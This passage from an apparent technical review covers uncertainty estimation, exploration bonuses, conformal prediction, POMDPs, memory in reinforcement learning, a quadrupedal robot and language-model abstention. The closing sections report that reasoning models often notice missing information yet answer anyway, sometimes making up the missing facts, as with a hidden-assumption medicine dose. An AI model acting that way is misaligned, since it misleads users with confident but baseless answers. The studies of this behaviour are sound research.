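*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the formula. Suppose four of five ensemble members are certain that a surface is pavement and the fifth gives this a probability of 90 per cent. The aleatoric part is 0.094 bits and the epistemic part is 0.048. For two classes, the researchers prove that when total uncertainty is this low, the epistemic share is largest if all members but one are completely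 certain, as here. A small ensemble that is confident overall must therefore have more aleatoric than epistemic uncertainty, regardless of what it has learned. The general case is still a conjecture. In their experiments, the epistemic share fell to about 20 per cent in the largest of four network sizes, and adding members raised it.

Young describes a problem in which longer training makes the estimate of epistemic uncertainty worse. All the training examples come from one place, where the labels are coin flips, but the question is about another place, where the label depends on a hidden switch. Even one example from the second place would reveal something about the switch, but no number of examples from the first would. The true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.53 bits, while the estimate from eight small networks fell from 0.33 bits early on to 0.0005 bits after 3,000 times as much training,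 because all eight had learned to predict 50/50. That prediction was sensible, but the formula classed nearly all the uncertainty as aleatoric.

The example is artificial, so it can't be used to estimate how often ensembles in use fail like this. But it raises a problem for defining epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove. More June photographs would teach a robot trained in June almost nothing about snow, so it may need different data. Young argues that the robot's makers cannot tell from a single number for epistemic uncertainty whether to collect more of the same data or different data.

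### Attempts to separate the two kinds

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested 19 methods of estimating uncertainty, 18 of them on ImageNet. For all twelve methods that allow the entropy split, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked the images in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.78 (1 means an identical order). Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has fewer examples of the kinds of image that are ambiguous, but the researchers estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. They conclude that the formula does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

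De Jong and colleagues reply that correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates is the wrong test, because if ambiguous images really are rarer, correct estimates should be correlated too. They instead change one kind of uncertainty at a time. Shrinking the training set should raise only the epistemic estimate, and shuffling some labels should raise only the aleatoric one.

With an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate followed the size of the training set and had almost no correlation with the effect of shuffled labels (0.015), as it should. The aleatoric estimate followed the shuffled labels but also changed with the size of the training set (a correlation of 0.947). When the researchers started from a network pretrained on other images, the two estimates were almost completely mixed. Mucsányi and colleagues had used pretrained networks, which may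 explain some of the difference between the two studies.

The argument about correlation is sound, but the results support only the epistemic half of the split. They are also averages over whole datasets, whereas a robot at a kerb needs an estimate for one image. De Jong and colleagues themselves say that these estimates are not ready for high-stakes use without careful testing. A stricter test needs data with known uncertainty. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) have released 13 partly synthetic datasets for this purpose in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*.

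Others defend the distinction by making it relative to the features measured or the models considered. *JUCAL* (2026) keeps both terms but notes that measuring an extra feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the split depend on the chosen class of models, because a richer model may explain what a simpler one treats as noise. On this view, wheel slip that is noise to a robot with only a camera becomes partly predictable when the robot also has a thermometer.

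In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) propose replacing the distinction between the two because researchers use the terms for more than two quantities. They instead measure uncertainty as the loss an agent expects from its best available action. Suppose the delivery robot incurs a loss of 1 if it stops, 0 if it rolls forward on pavement, and 20 if it rolls forward on road. If the robot thinks the two surfaces are equally likely, it should stop, and its uncertainty is 1. If it is 99 per cent sure the surface is pavement, it should roll forward, and its uncertainty is 0.2. The reducible part of this uncertainty is the amount by which more data from a specified source would lower it on average.

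This definition makes clear what the number is for, but it doesn't help with the frozen canal, because the 0.2 depends on the network's own 99 per cent. The researchers stress that only a comparison with outside data can show whether to trust a model.

### The noisy TV

Mixing up the two kinds of uncertainty can also change what a reinforcement learning agent does. When rewards are rare, designers often add a bonus for reaching situations that the agent predicts badly, assuming it can learn something there. A television showing random static breaks that assumption. Suppose each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best possible prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 however long the agent watches. The error in a new corridor might start at the same level, but it falls as the agent learns what the corridor looks like. The agent then gets a larger bonus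 for watching the television, so it stays there.

One early defence against the noisy television was to have the agent predict only those features that help to identify its own actions. This excludes a television that runs by itself, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that it does not exclude one the agent can operate with a remote control.

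That weakness led to random network distillation, in which one network has fixed random weights and a second learns to reproduce its output for each observation, rather than predict what happens next. The bonus is the difference between their outputs. The correct output for a given picture never changes, so the error shrinks as the agent sees the picture again. The bonus for watching a television that switches at random between 30 still images therefore soon disappears. With static, every frame is new, and the bonus disappears only if what the second network learned from old frames carries over to new ones. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still lists novelty bonuses among those that can draw an agent to noise.

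Bootstrapped value networks measure uncertainty about returns rather than about images. The agent keeps several estimates of every action's value, for example ten, and trains each on a different random sample of its experience. At the start of each episode, it picks one estimate and uses it to choose actions until the episode ends. Where the estimates differ, the agent tries different routes in different episodes. If a television never affects the reward, all ten estimates end up giving the same value to watching it, so static alone won't keep the agent there.

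Random rewards can hold the agent's interest for a while, because the estimates come to agree only slowly. If a slot machine's payouts have a standard deviation of 1, averages over resampled records of 100 plays differ by about 0.1, and over 10,000 plays by about 0.01. As with ensembles, if all ten estimates give a low value to a door that the agent has never opened, it may never try the door. One remedy adds a different fixed random network to each estimate, which keeps the estimates apart where data are missing, but someone has to choose the size of these random parts. Young found a similar problem in simple linear models that fit their data exactly. Doubling the scale of the random starting weights quadruples the variance of the predictions on new inputs, even though the amount left to learn is the same.

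The first proposed solution, from 1991, was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. The error on static stays at 0.25, so the agent gets no reward for watching it, while a corridor whose error drops from 0.25 to 0.10 gives a reward of 0.15. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* develops a version of this idea. The method should work on both kinds of television, but the agent may give up on something it could learn only slowly, because slow progress is hard to distinguish from none.

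### Sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction turns a network's output into a set of classes, without changing the network, and gives a guarantee about how often the set contains the right class. Suppose the robot's makers want sets that contain the right class at least 90 per cent of the time. They set aside 99 labelled photographs that the network did not train on. Each photograph's score is one minus the probability the network assigned to the correct class. The makers sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as a threshold. With $n$ photographs and an allowed error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold's position in the sorted list is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.

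If the threshold is 0.8, the set for a new photograph contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. The network assigns the dropped kerb probabilities of 0.66 for pavement, 0.24 for road and 0.10 for grass, so the set is pavement and road.

The guarantee assumes that the 99 photographs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest 90 at least 90 per cent of the time. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, though its sets will be larger.

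The 90 per cent coverage is an average, so if nine photographs in ten are easy, it could consist of 95 per cent on the easy ones and 45 per cent on the rest. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which fails if the makers calibrate in June and use the robot in November. A photograph of the frozen canal could then get a set containing only "pavement", with no sign that the guarantee no longer holds. In reinforcement learning, exchangeability is doubtful even without a change of season, because the agent's actions affect what it sees next.

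The ordinary method also assumes that each photograph has one correct class. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz and colleagues, 2023) shows that calibrating on the majority vote can go wrong when annotators disagree. For the photograph with six votes for "cat" and four for "dog", a set containing only "cat" always includes the majority label, but includes a randomly chosen annotator's label only 60 per cent of the time. The paper's alternative, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws several labels for each photograph from the annotators' distribution and uses them all. It averages p-values, which measure how unusual a candidate label would be. An average of p-values is valid only up to a factor of two, so the guarantee drops from $1-\alpha$ to $1-2\alpha$, or 80 per cent in the example.

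*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) restores the 90 per cent guarantee by using e-values as the measure of evidence. An e-value is never negative, and if the candidate label is right, its average is at most 1, so it reaches 10 at most one time in ten. The method excludes labels with an e-value of 10 or more. The average of several e-values is still an e-value, so the extra labels do not weaken the guarantee.

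### "Epistemic AI"

Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* that a single probability distribution can't fully express ignorance. The chance of drawing the ace of spades from a standard pack is 1/52. Someone with an unknown pack, which may have missing or duplicate cards, might also answer 1/52 if they had to give one number. The researchers want networks to return "second-order" measures, such as a range of probabilities or a set of probability distributions (a credal set). For the unknown pack, the range could start wide and narrow as cards turn up. They report that in tests on CIFAR-10, four models of this kind detected unfamiliar images better than Bayesian networks and ensembles did, and balanced accuracy and calibration better.

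The card example is weaker than it looks, because a Bayesian can assign probabilities to the possible packs. Suppose the first card is the ace of spades, and someone puts it back and shuffles. The probability of drawing it again stays at 1/52 for the standard pack but rises for the unknown pack, which may hold several such aces. So a distribution over packs records the difference between knowledge and ignorance. Manchingal and colleagues grant that layered models like this can represent epistemic uncertainty, but object that they take too much computation in large problems. They also object that any prior is partly arbitrary, which is a stronger point when data are scarce.

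Wimmer and colleagues share some of these doubts about single distributions, but they warn that separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is not necessarily simpler in more general frameworks. Sets of probabilities don't automatically solve the problem of the frozen canal either. One way to build a range is to take the lowest and highest predictions of an ensemble. If every member gives "pavement" 99 per cent, both ends of that range are 99 per cent.

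## Acting when an observation does not reveal the state

Ensembles and conformal sets describe the uncertainty in a single prediction. An agent makes many decisions in a row, so it can also combine its current observation with earlier ones, and act to get a better view. When a parked van blocks the delivery robot's view, the robot can remember the cyclist who rode behind the van a second ago, or wait for the cyclist to come out.

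### Belief states

The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it as a Markov decision process with a set of possible observations and an observation function. The function $O(o \mid s', a)$ gives the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

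The agent receives only $o$, so it keeps a belief state $b$. After each action and observation it updates the probability $b(s)$ of every state:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a) \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum gives the probability that the action led to each state, before accounting for the observation. Multiplying by $O$ gives more weight to states that fit the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

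Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east. Square 3 is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts on one of those three with equal probability and tries to move east. It succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west. If a wall blocks the move, it stays where it is. If the robot doesn't see the goal after its first move, its belief for squares 1, 2 and 4 is 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it still doesn't see the goal after trying to move east again, the belief is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot is now fairly sure that it is at the east end, even though it has seen only identical squares, because from either of the other starting squares it would probably have reached the goal by now.

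A correctly calculated belief state contains everything in the history that helps predict the future. The agent can therefore treat the belief as the state and apply the Bellman equation to it.

### The tiger problem

The best-known example of a POMDP has two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen, which subtracts 1 point and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85 per cent of the time. Whenever the agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind one of the doors at random and the game continues.

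At the start, opening either door is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. Its belief in "left" is now 0.85, and opening the right-hand door is worth

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

so it should listen again. If the second sound also comes from the left, the belief becomes

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.97$$

and opening the door is worth about 6.7. If the two sounds disagree, they cancel out and the belief returns to 0.5.

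With only one decision left, the agent should open a door when its belief that the door is safe is above 0.90. Below that, listening has a higher expected reward, even though it loses 1 point. If the game goes on indefinitely, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other. Kaelbling and colleagues also solved a version in which hearing is only 65 per cent accurate, where the difference has to be five. A difference of four gives a belief of 0.92, but with more decisions to come, listening again has a higher expected total reward than opening a door.

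An agent that rounds its belief to the likelier category opens a door too early. After one sound, it treats a 0.85 probability that the tiger is on the left as certainty and ignores the 15 per cent chance that it is on the right. Opening the right-hand door then seems to be worth 10, and listening again seems to waste 1. The agent meets the tiger 15 per cent of the time and loses an average of 7.5 per door, including the penalty for listening. The agent that waits until one side leads by two sounds has equally accurate hearing, but it listens about 2.7 times per door, meets the tiger 3 per cent of the time and gains an average of about 4.0.

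Exact planning quickly becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. A plan must specify an action for every possible sequence of sounds, so with three actions and two sounds there are 27 possible two-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans. Algorithms can discard most of them (only five of the 27 are ever the best), but many problems with just a few states remain intractable. The belief update also needs the functions $T$ and $O$, and nobody can write down the probability of every image a street camera might produce.

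### How deep agents remember

Deep agents usually learn a substitute for the belief state. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state $h$, and updates it with each observation:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

In the tiger problem, one number would be enough to summarize the sounds heard so far. It starts at 0, rises by 1.73 with each sound from the left and falls by 1.73 with each sound from the right. The total is the natural logarithm of the odds that the tiger is on the left, because each sound multiplies or divides those odds by 0.85/0.15 = 5.67. A network could learn a rule like this from rewards, without being told how accurate the hearing is.

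The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network, computes new content $\tilde h_t$ and a gate $z_t$ between 0 and 1 for each number in the hidden state, then sets $h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde h_t$. When the gate is near 0, the old value barely changes, so the network can retain information for many steps.

A transformer instead keeps the recent observations themselves and calculates how much weight to give each one. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* that it uses a window of fixed length. It loses any observation older than that. A recurrent network has no fixed limit, but it has to compress the whole past into its hidden state.

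A learned world model is a network that predicts the next observation and reward, and the policy can use the model's internal state as memory. In the tiger problem, the next sound comes from the left with probability 0.85b + 0.15(1 − b), where b is the believed probability that the tiger is on the left. A model that always predicts this correctly must store b in some form. The model can also learn from every sound, whereas the large rewards come only when a door opens. But it may use much of its capacity to predict details that don't affect the reward, such as moving leaves.

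### Tests with and without memory

The clearest tests of memory are tasks that an agent cannot solve without it. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) used a task in which the agent sees a one-bit cue, then a series of zeros, and has to report the cue at the end. An agent without memory can only guess, so it is right half the time. An agent with a GRU was always right at delays of up to 128 steps, and one with a linear recurrent unit (LRU), a newer design, at delays of up to 512.

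The researchers then left the recurrent part at its random starting weights and trained only the layers around it. The frozen GRU still worked at 128 steps and the frozen LRU at 256. An LRU can retain the cue without training because its hidden state is a set of running totals, each of which shrinks by a fixed factor at every step before the new input is added. With a factor of 0.99, about 8 per cent of the cue is left after 256 steps, while with a factor of 0.9 almost nothing is. Random weights supply a range of factors, and the trained layers learn which totals to use.

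The average scores on broader tests were as follows (higher is better):

| Test | LRU, trained | LRU, frozen | GRU, trained | GRU, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 settings of small games and pole balancing, some with noisy readings | 0.458 | 0.464 | 0.435 | 0.386 |
| 7 simulated robot tasks with positions or velocities hidden | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |
| 4 games seen as images | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

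In these tests, training the memory helped the LRU little or not at all and helped the GRU moderately. The result may not extend to tasks that need a particular kind of memory. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at counting tasks.

As of October 2026, the usual approach is still to train a recurrent network together with the policy. This is partly because of *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021). Earlier work had found recurrent networks worse than methods built for particular kinds of hidden information. Ni and colleagues chose the architecture and settings more carefully, and their recurrent networks beat the specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments.

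But a higher score doesn't always mean that memory helped. Tao and colleagues trained some agents on simulated walking tasks with the full state and no memory, and others with a recurrent network and only part of the state. The recurrent agents did better more often than not. Memory can't supply more than the full state contains, so the recurrent network must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the task easier to learn. The seven robot tasks in the table hide information in the same way, so their scores are weaker evidence about memory than the cue test is. When only velocities are missing, an agent can also work them out from the last few positions, so it hardly needs a memory.

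Tao and colleagues recommend first checking whether extra information improves the score of an otherwise identical agent. In the game Battleship, for example, one agent learns only whether its last shot hit, and another sees a grid of all its earlier hits and misses. If the second agent scores much higher, a good memory could help the first close the gap.

### Noise on top of missing information

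Real sensors often leave out part of the state and add noise to the rest. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (Li, Shan and colleagues, December 2025) proposes a method called CaDiff to handle both problems. It looks for a "causal state", a summary of the observation that predicts the next state and reward as well as the observation itself does. A delivery robot's causal state would include the distance to the kerb but not the colour of the shopfronts.

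In CaDiff, a recurrent network turns observations into a first, noisy version of this summary. A diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise in small steps, then cleans it. Such models normally learn by removing noise that has been added to clean data. CaDiff removes a few more steps of noise than it adds, on the assumption that the sensor has already added that much. Training also penalises differences between the rewards and next states predicted from the summary and those predicted from the observation.

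The researchers tested CaDiff on three simulated walking robots, hiding either positions or velocities and adding random noise to both observations and rewards. Its returns were at least 14 per cent higher than those of soft actor-critic, the ordinary learning method it builds on, and at least 29 per cent higher than those of a method that only removes noise. They did not compare it with a plain recurrent agent, so the gain over soft actor-critic may come partly from having a memory. Each CaDiff update took about 200 milliseconds, compared with 25 for soft actor-critic.

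Li and colleagues conclude that CaDiff stays stable under strong noise, but their own figures support this only in part. These are the best returns at each noise level:

| Robot and what it observes | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, positions | 791 | 789 | 648 |
| Ant, velocities | 574 | 615 | 538 |
| Hopper, positions | 214 | 24 | 26 |
| Hopper, velocities | 183 | 50 | 49 |
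| Walker, positions | 285 | 34 | 36 |
| Walker, velocities | 65 | 65 | 62 |

The four-legged Ant performs well despite the noise. In three of the other four cases, the return falls by 73 to 89 per cent as the noise rises from 0.1 to 0.5. It barely changes at higher noise levels, but it is already low by then.

### Leaving out the categories

The example of the rounding agent in the tiger problem suggests passing continuous features straight to the policy instead of first converting them to a category. At a dropped kerb, the policy could then use the height and slope to slow down a little for a shallow ramp and more for a steep one. Its behaviour would not change abruptly at the point where the most likely label switches from "pavement" to "road". Uber's test car discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, which could not happen with a policy that works directly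 from positions without classifying her.

However, categories are useful to people. Engineers can't easily write a rule such as "never enter a road without stopping" if no part of the network represents "road". Investigators could reconstruct the Uber crash almost moment by moment because the car had recorded its classifications and predicted paths. They would have learned much less from a record of several hundred unnamed features. Labelled photographs also provide cheap training data, and without them the network has to learn what matters from rewards or demonstrations.

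Continuous inputs also don't change the form of the output, so a policy can still steer into an obstacle that it observes clearly.

### Passing on the left or the right

Suppose people have steered the delivery robot around a bollard many times, half of them turning 30 degrees to the left (+30) and half 30 degrees to the right (−30). A network learns to imitate them by minimising the squared error of its steering angle $a$:

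$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a - 30)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a + 30)^2 = a^2 + 900$$

The error is lowest at a = 0, which leads straight into the bollard. Either correct answer has an error of 1,800, twice the error at a = 0.

An agent that learns from rewards is less likely to make this mistake, because hitting the bollard lowers its reward. Q-learning avoids it altogether if the agent chooses from a list of angles, because it picks the angle with the highest value instead of averaging. But many policies for continuous actions output a single bell curve, which can't cover both sides without also covering the middle.

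A mixture policy outputs several bell curves, each with a weight $w_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a width $\sigma_k$:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_k w_k\, \mathcal{N}(a;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

Suppose the human drivers' steering angles had a standard deviation of about 5 degrees on each side, and any angle within 15 degrees of straight ahead hits the bollard. The best-fitting single bell curve is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 30 degrees, so 38 per cent of the angles drawn from it hit the bollard. With two curves centred on +30 and −30, only about 0.1 per cent of the angles hit it. Training favours the two-curve mixture because the average negative log-likelihood of the recorded angles is 3.72 with two curves and 4.83 with one. When the robot acts, it has to pick one of the curves, because averaging their centres would give 0 and steer it into the bollard.

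A diffusion policy doesn't need a fixed number of curves. In training, the program adds noise to the recorded angles and the network learns to estimate the originals. To act, the robot starts from a random number and removes the noise in stages. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the current value is $y$, the best estimate of the original angle (ignoring the small variation on each side) is

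$$30 \tanh\!\left(\frac{30\,y}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

For y = 10, this gives 9.6 when σ is 30 and 29.9 when σ is 10. The early estimates average left and right, but as the noise shrinks they move to whichever side the value is already on. The random starting number therefore determines the side, and the robot ends up at about +30 or −30 and hardly ever in between.

This takes several passes through the network for each action. Both methods can also switch between left and right from one moment to the next, so designers may have the robot commit to a short sequence of actions.

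### A legged robot that weighs its sensors

*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applied several of these ideas to ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The robot measures the ground ahead with lidar or depth cameras, and software turns the measurements into a map of heights. The map shows steps before the robot reaches them, but it is often wrong. A reflective metal floor showed up as a trench, snow left the map empty, and overhanging branches looked like tall obstacles. Sensors in the joints and body are more dependable, but they register a step only when a leg hits it.

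Training in simulation had two stages. First, a "teacher" policy learned to walk by reinforcement learning, with exact information about the terrain, the friction and the forces on the robot. Then a "student" policy learned to copy the teacher's actions using only the information the real robot would have. The researchers added noise to the student's map, chosen at random rather than to do the most harm. The noise was ordinary in 60 per cent of cases. In 30 per cent it shifted the heights around each foot by a large amount, as happens when the robot misjudges its own position, and in 10 per cent it was so strong that the map was useless.

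The student has a GRU that combines the joint readings, the map features $l$ and its memory into a preliminary belief $b'$. A gate $\alpha$ then determines how much of the map to add:

$$\alpha = \sigma(g_a(b')), \qquad b = g_b(b') + \alpha \odot l$$

Here $g_a$ and $g_b$ are small networks, $\sigma$ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists item by item. Each value of $\alpha$ controls how much of the corresponding map feature enters the belief, from almost none near 0 to almost all near 1. The student learned when to discount the map, without programmed rules, because it was trained to match the teacher's actions and to reconstruct the true terrain from its belief.

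The researchers tested the robot with misleading obstacles. The sensors registered a foam block as solid, so the robot prepared to step onto it. When its foot sank in, the robot lowered its estimate of the block's height and kept the new estimate after lifting the foot. It walked into a transparent block as if the ground were flat, then raised its height estimate on contact. With its sensors covered, the robot hit the first stair, adjusted its gait and climbed the rest.

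They also compared the new controller with an earlier one that used no map. The earlier controller began to fail at steps of 20 centimetres, while the new one reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres. The new controller also walked twice as fast on flat ground, at 1.2 metres per second. It completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike in 78 minutes without falling, close to the 76 minutes a hiking planner suggests for people. The researchers report no falls in their outdoor deployments, which is impressive evidence of reliability, although they chose the routes themselves.

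Memory seems to have mattered more than the gate. A student without a recurrent network failed to reconstruct the hidden information, such as friction. The gate reduced the squared difference between the student's and teacher's actions, averaged over ten kinds of terrain, by 11.5 per cent when the map was good and by 4.5 per cent when it was bad.

The squared error in this training could cause the averaging problem again. A solid block and a foam block look the same on the map but require different steps, so the student may learn to take a step between the two until a foot makes contact. It doesn't have to average left and right, because the teacher has already chosen between them.

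A more serious weakness appears at cliffs and stepping stones, where the map has no data for the ground behind an edge. The policy acts as if the surface continues, so the robot may step off and fall. Miki and colleagues suggest that a robot with an explicit estimate of its uncertainty could probe the ground with a foot first. The training method may also contribute to the problem. A teacher with exact terrain data never needs to probe, so a student that copies it gets no examples of probing. In the tiger problem, a student would likewise never learn to listen if it copied a teacher that could see the tiger and always opened the correct door at once.

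A later paper, *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026), describes a single policy, running entirely on the robot, that lets a four-legged robot cross stairs, hurdles, gaps, fallen branches and stepping stones. The robot reached its top speed of 6 metres per second only momentarily, while dropping down from an obstacle, so this figure isn't comparable with ANYmal's 1.2 metres per second on flat ground.

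## Questions that lack the information needed to answer them

A language model that lacks information can ask for it, much as a robot at a cliff edge could test the ground with a foot before stepping. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram. The question leaves out the dog's weight, and the answer is 50 mg for a 10-kilogram dog but 150 mg for a 30-kilogram dog. The input is therefore ambiguous, even though it contains no error. More training data would not help, because only the owner can find out the weight.

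A question that lacks necessary information is different from a hard question. A competition mathematics problem may have exactly one answer even if the model can't find it, and a better model might solve it. But no model can work out the dog's dose from the question alone.

### Abstaining, asking and assuming

The model can abstain ("I can't work that out without her weight"), ask a clarifying question ("How much does she weigh?"), or state an assumption and answer ("If she weighs 20 kilograms, give her 100 mg"). Abstaining leaves the owner to decide what to do next. Asking requires a reply from the owner but usually leads to an answer, much as listening does in the tiger problem. Stating an assumption works well when the user can check it quickly and a wrong one does little harm, as with a recipe for four people. Answering only "Give her 100 mg" is dangerous because it hides the assumption.

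Most tests accept several kinds of response without distinguishing between them, so we can't tell from a good score which kind a user would get. Kirichenko and colleagues count caveats and partial answers as abstaining. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) also counts a clarifying question, or a separate answer for each reading of the question.

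Models that can indicate when they don't know an answer may still be bad at asking for missing information. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) reports that, in a contest on answering questions from documents, Claude 4.5 Haiku responded that it didn't know on 79 per cent of unanswerable questions. It scored 0.34 on underspecified questions, compared with 0.78 on answerable ones. The benchmark's creators found that models tend to commit to one plausible reading even when prompted to ask for more information.

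### When a guess pays

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, a guess earns $p$ on average, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. Even with a 10 per cent chance of naming the right dose, the model has a higher expected reward if it guesses.

If a wrong answer costs $c$, the model should answer only when

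$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With c = 3, the threshold is 0.75, and the guess about the dog is worth 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6.

A designer can instead reward abstention. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, give 1 for success, an intermediate reward $f$ for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error. The threshold probability of success for answering is then $f$. Setting $f = 0.75$ is equivalent to an error penalty of $c = 3$, because adding 3 to the rewards 1, 0 and −3 and dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.75 and 0.

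Training may still fail to find the policy that these rewards favour. Arora and colleagues trained a small network that could either solve a maze or walk to an easily reached safe square. With a reward of 0.4 for the safe square, two standard methods soon produced a policy that always went there. Early in training, the network rarely solved the maze, so the safe square was then the better choice. Once the network went there almost every time, it had hardly any attempts at the maze to learn from, and the updates shrank towards zero. With a reward of 0.1, the network trained by one of these methods almost stopped going to the safe square.

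Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximises

$$(1-f)\ln P(\text{success}) + f \ln\bigl(1 - P(\text{error})\bigr)$$

The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so the model still has an incentive to try. This also changes what the model should do when its chance of being right is below the threshold $f$. If it answers a question with probability $a$ and is then right with probability $p$, the formula is highest at $a = (1-f)/(1-p)$, or at 1 if that is smaller. The model should therefore always answer when $p$ is at least $f$, and sometimes answer when $p$ is lower. With $f = 0.75$ and $p = 0.1$, it should guess 28 per cent of the time, which is far too often when the question is about a dose of medicine.

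On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, GracefulRL with f = 0.8 had an error rate of 8.9 per cent, compared with 79.1 per cent for ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. Its success rate was 3.1 percentage points lower. The success rate with ordinary rewards was at most 20.9 per cent, so the number of correct answers fell by at least one seventh. These problems all have solutions, so the result concerns hard questions rather than incomplete ones.

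### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, alongside answerable ones. They made three of the datasets by taking mathematics and science problems and deleting everything before the final question. The unanswerable questions fall into six overlapping kinds:

| Kind | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows the answer | Is there life on other planets? |
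| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did Einstein land on the Moon? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who won yesterday's match? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | Is tea better than coffee? |
| Underspecified context | The background lacks a needed fact | Ann gave away 3 apples. How many are left? |
| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear | Who is the prime minister? |

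They tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, and measured how often each abstained when it should have. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time. The rates ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical cases. Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters barely changed its average.

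To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built on. The reasoning versions abstained 24 per cent less on average. They also abstained less in mathematics, where s1.1 solved more of the answerable problems but often made up the missing facts in the unanswerable ones.

Letting s1.1 reason for longer didn't make it abstain more often either. The researchers cut off its reasoning after 512 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) and made it respond. With more tokens, its accuracy rose, while its abstention rate stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed the same trend, but results for o1 were mixed.

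The reward is one likely cause. The researchers tested Tülu 3 after each training stage, and abstention fell after the RLVR stage, as we would expect if the checker gives no reward for "I don't know". But abstention on underspecified contexts had already dropped sharply in the first stage, when the model was trained to imitate written answers. DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 were also trained to imitate worked solutions rather than with rewards. Training examples in which every question has an answer may therefore reduce abstention as much as the reward does.

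### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Reasoning models often fail to abstain even when they notice that a question lacks necessary information. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model noticed the gap in 45.3 per cent of incomplete questions but abstained in only 18.6 per cent. The paper's method, Judge-Then-Solve, raised abstention to 88.5 per cent by training the model to decide first whether a question is answerable and to stop at once if it isn't.

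Tsvilodub and colleagues reward the model for stopping soon after it notices. If the reasoning has $n$ sentences and sentence $k$ is the first to mention missing information, then

$$\text{reward} = 0.5 + 0.5\,A - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

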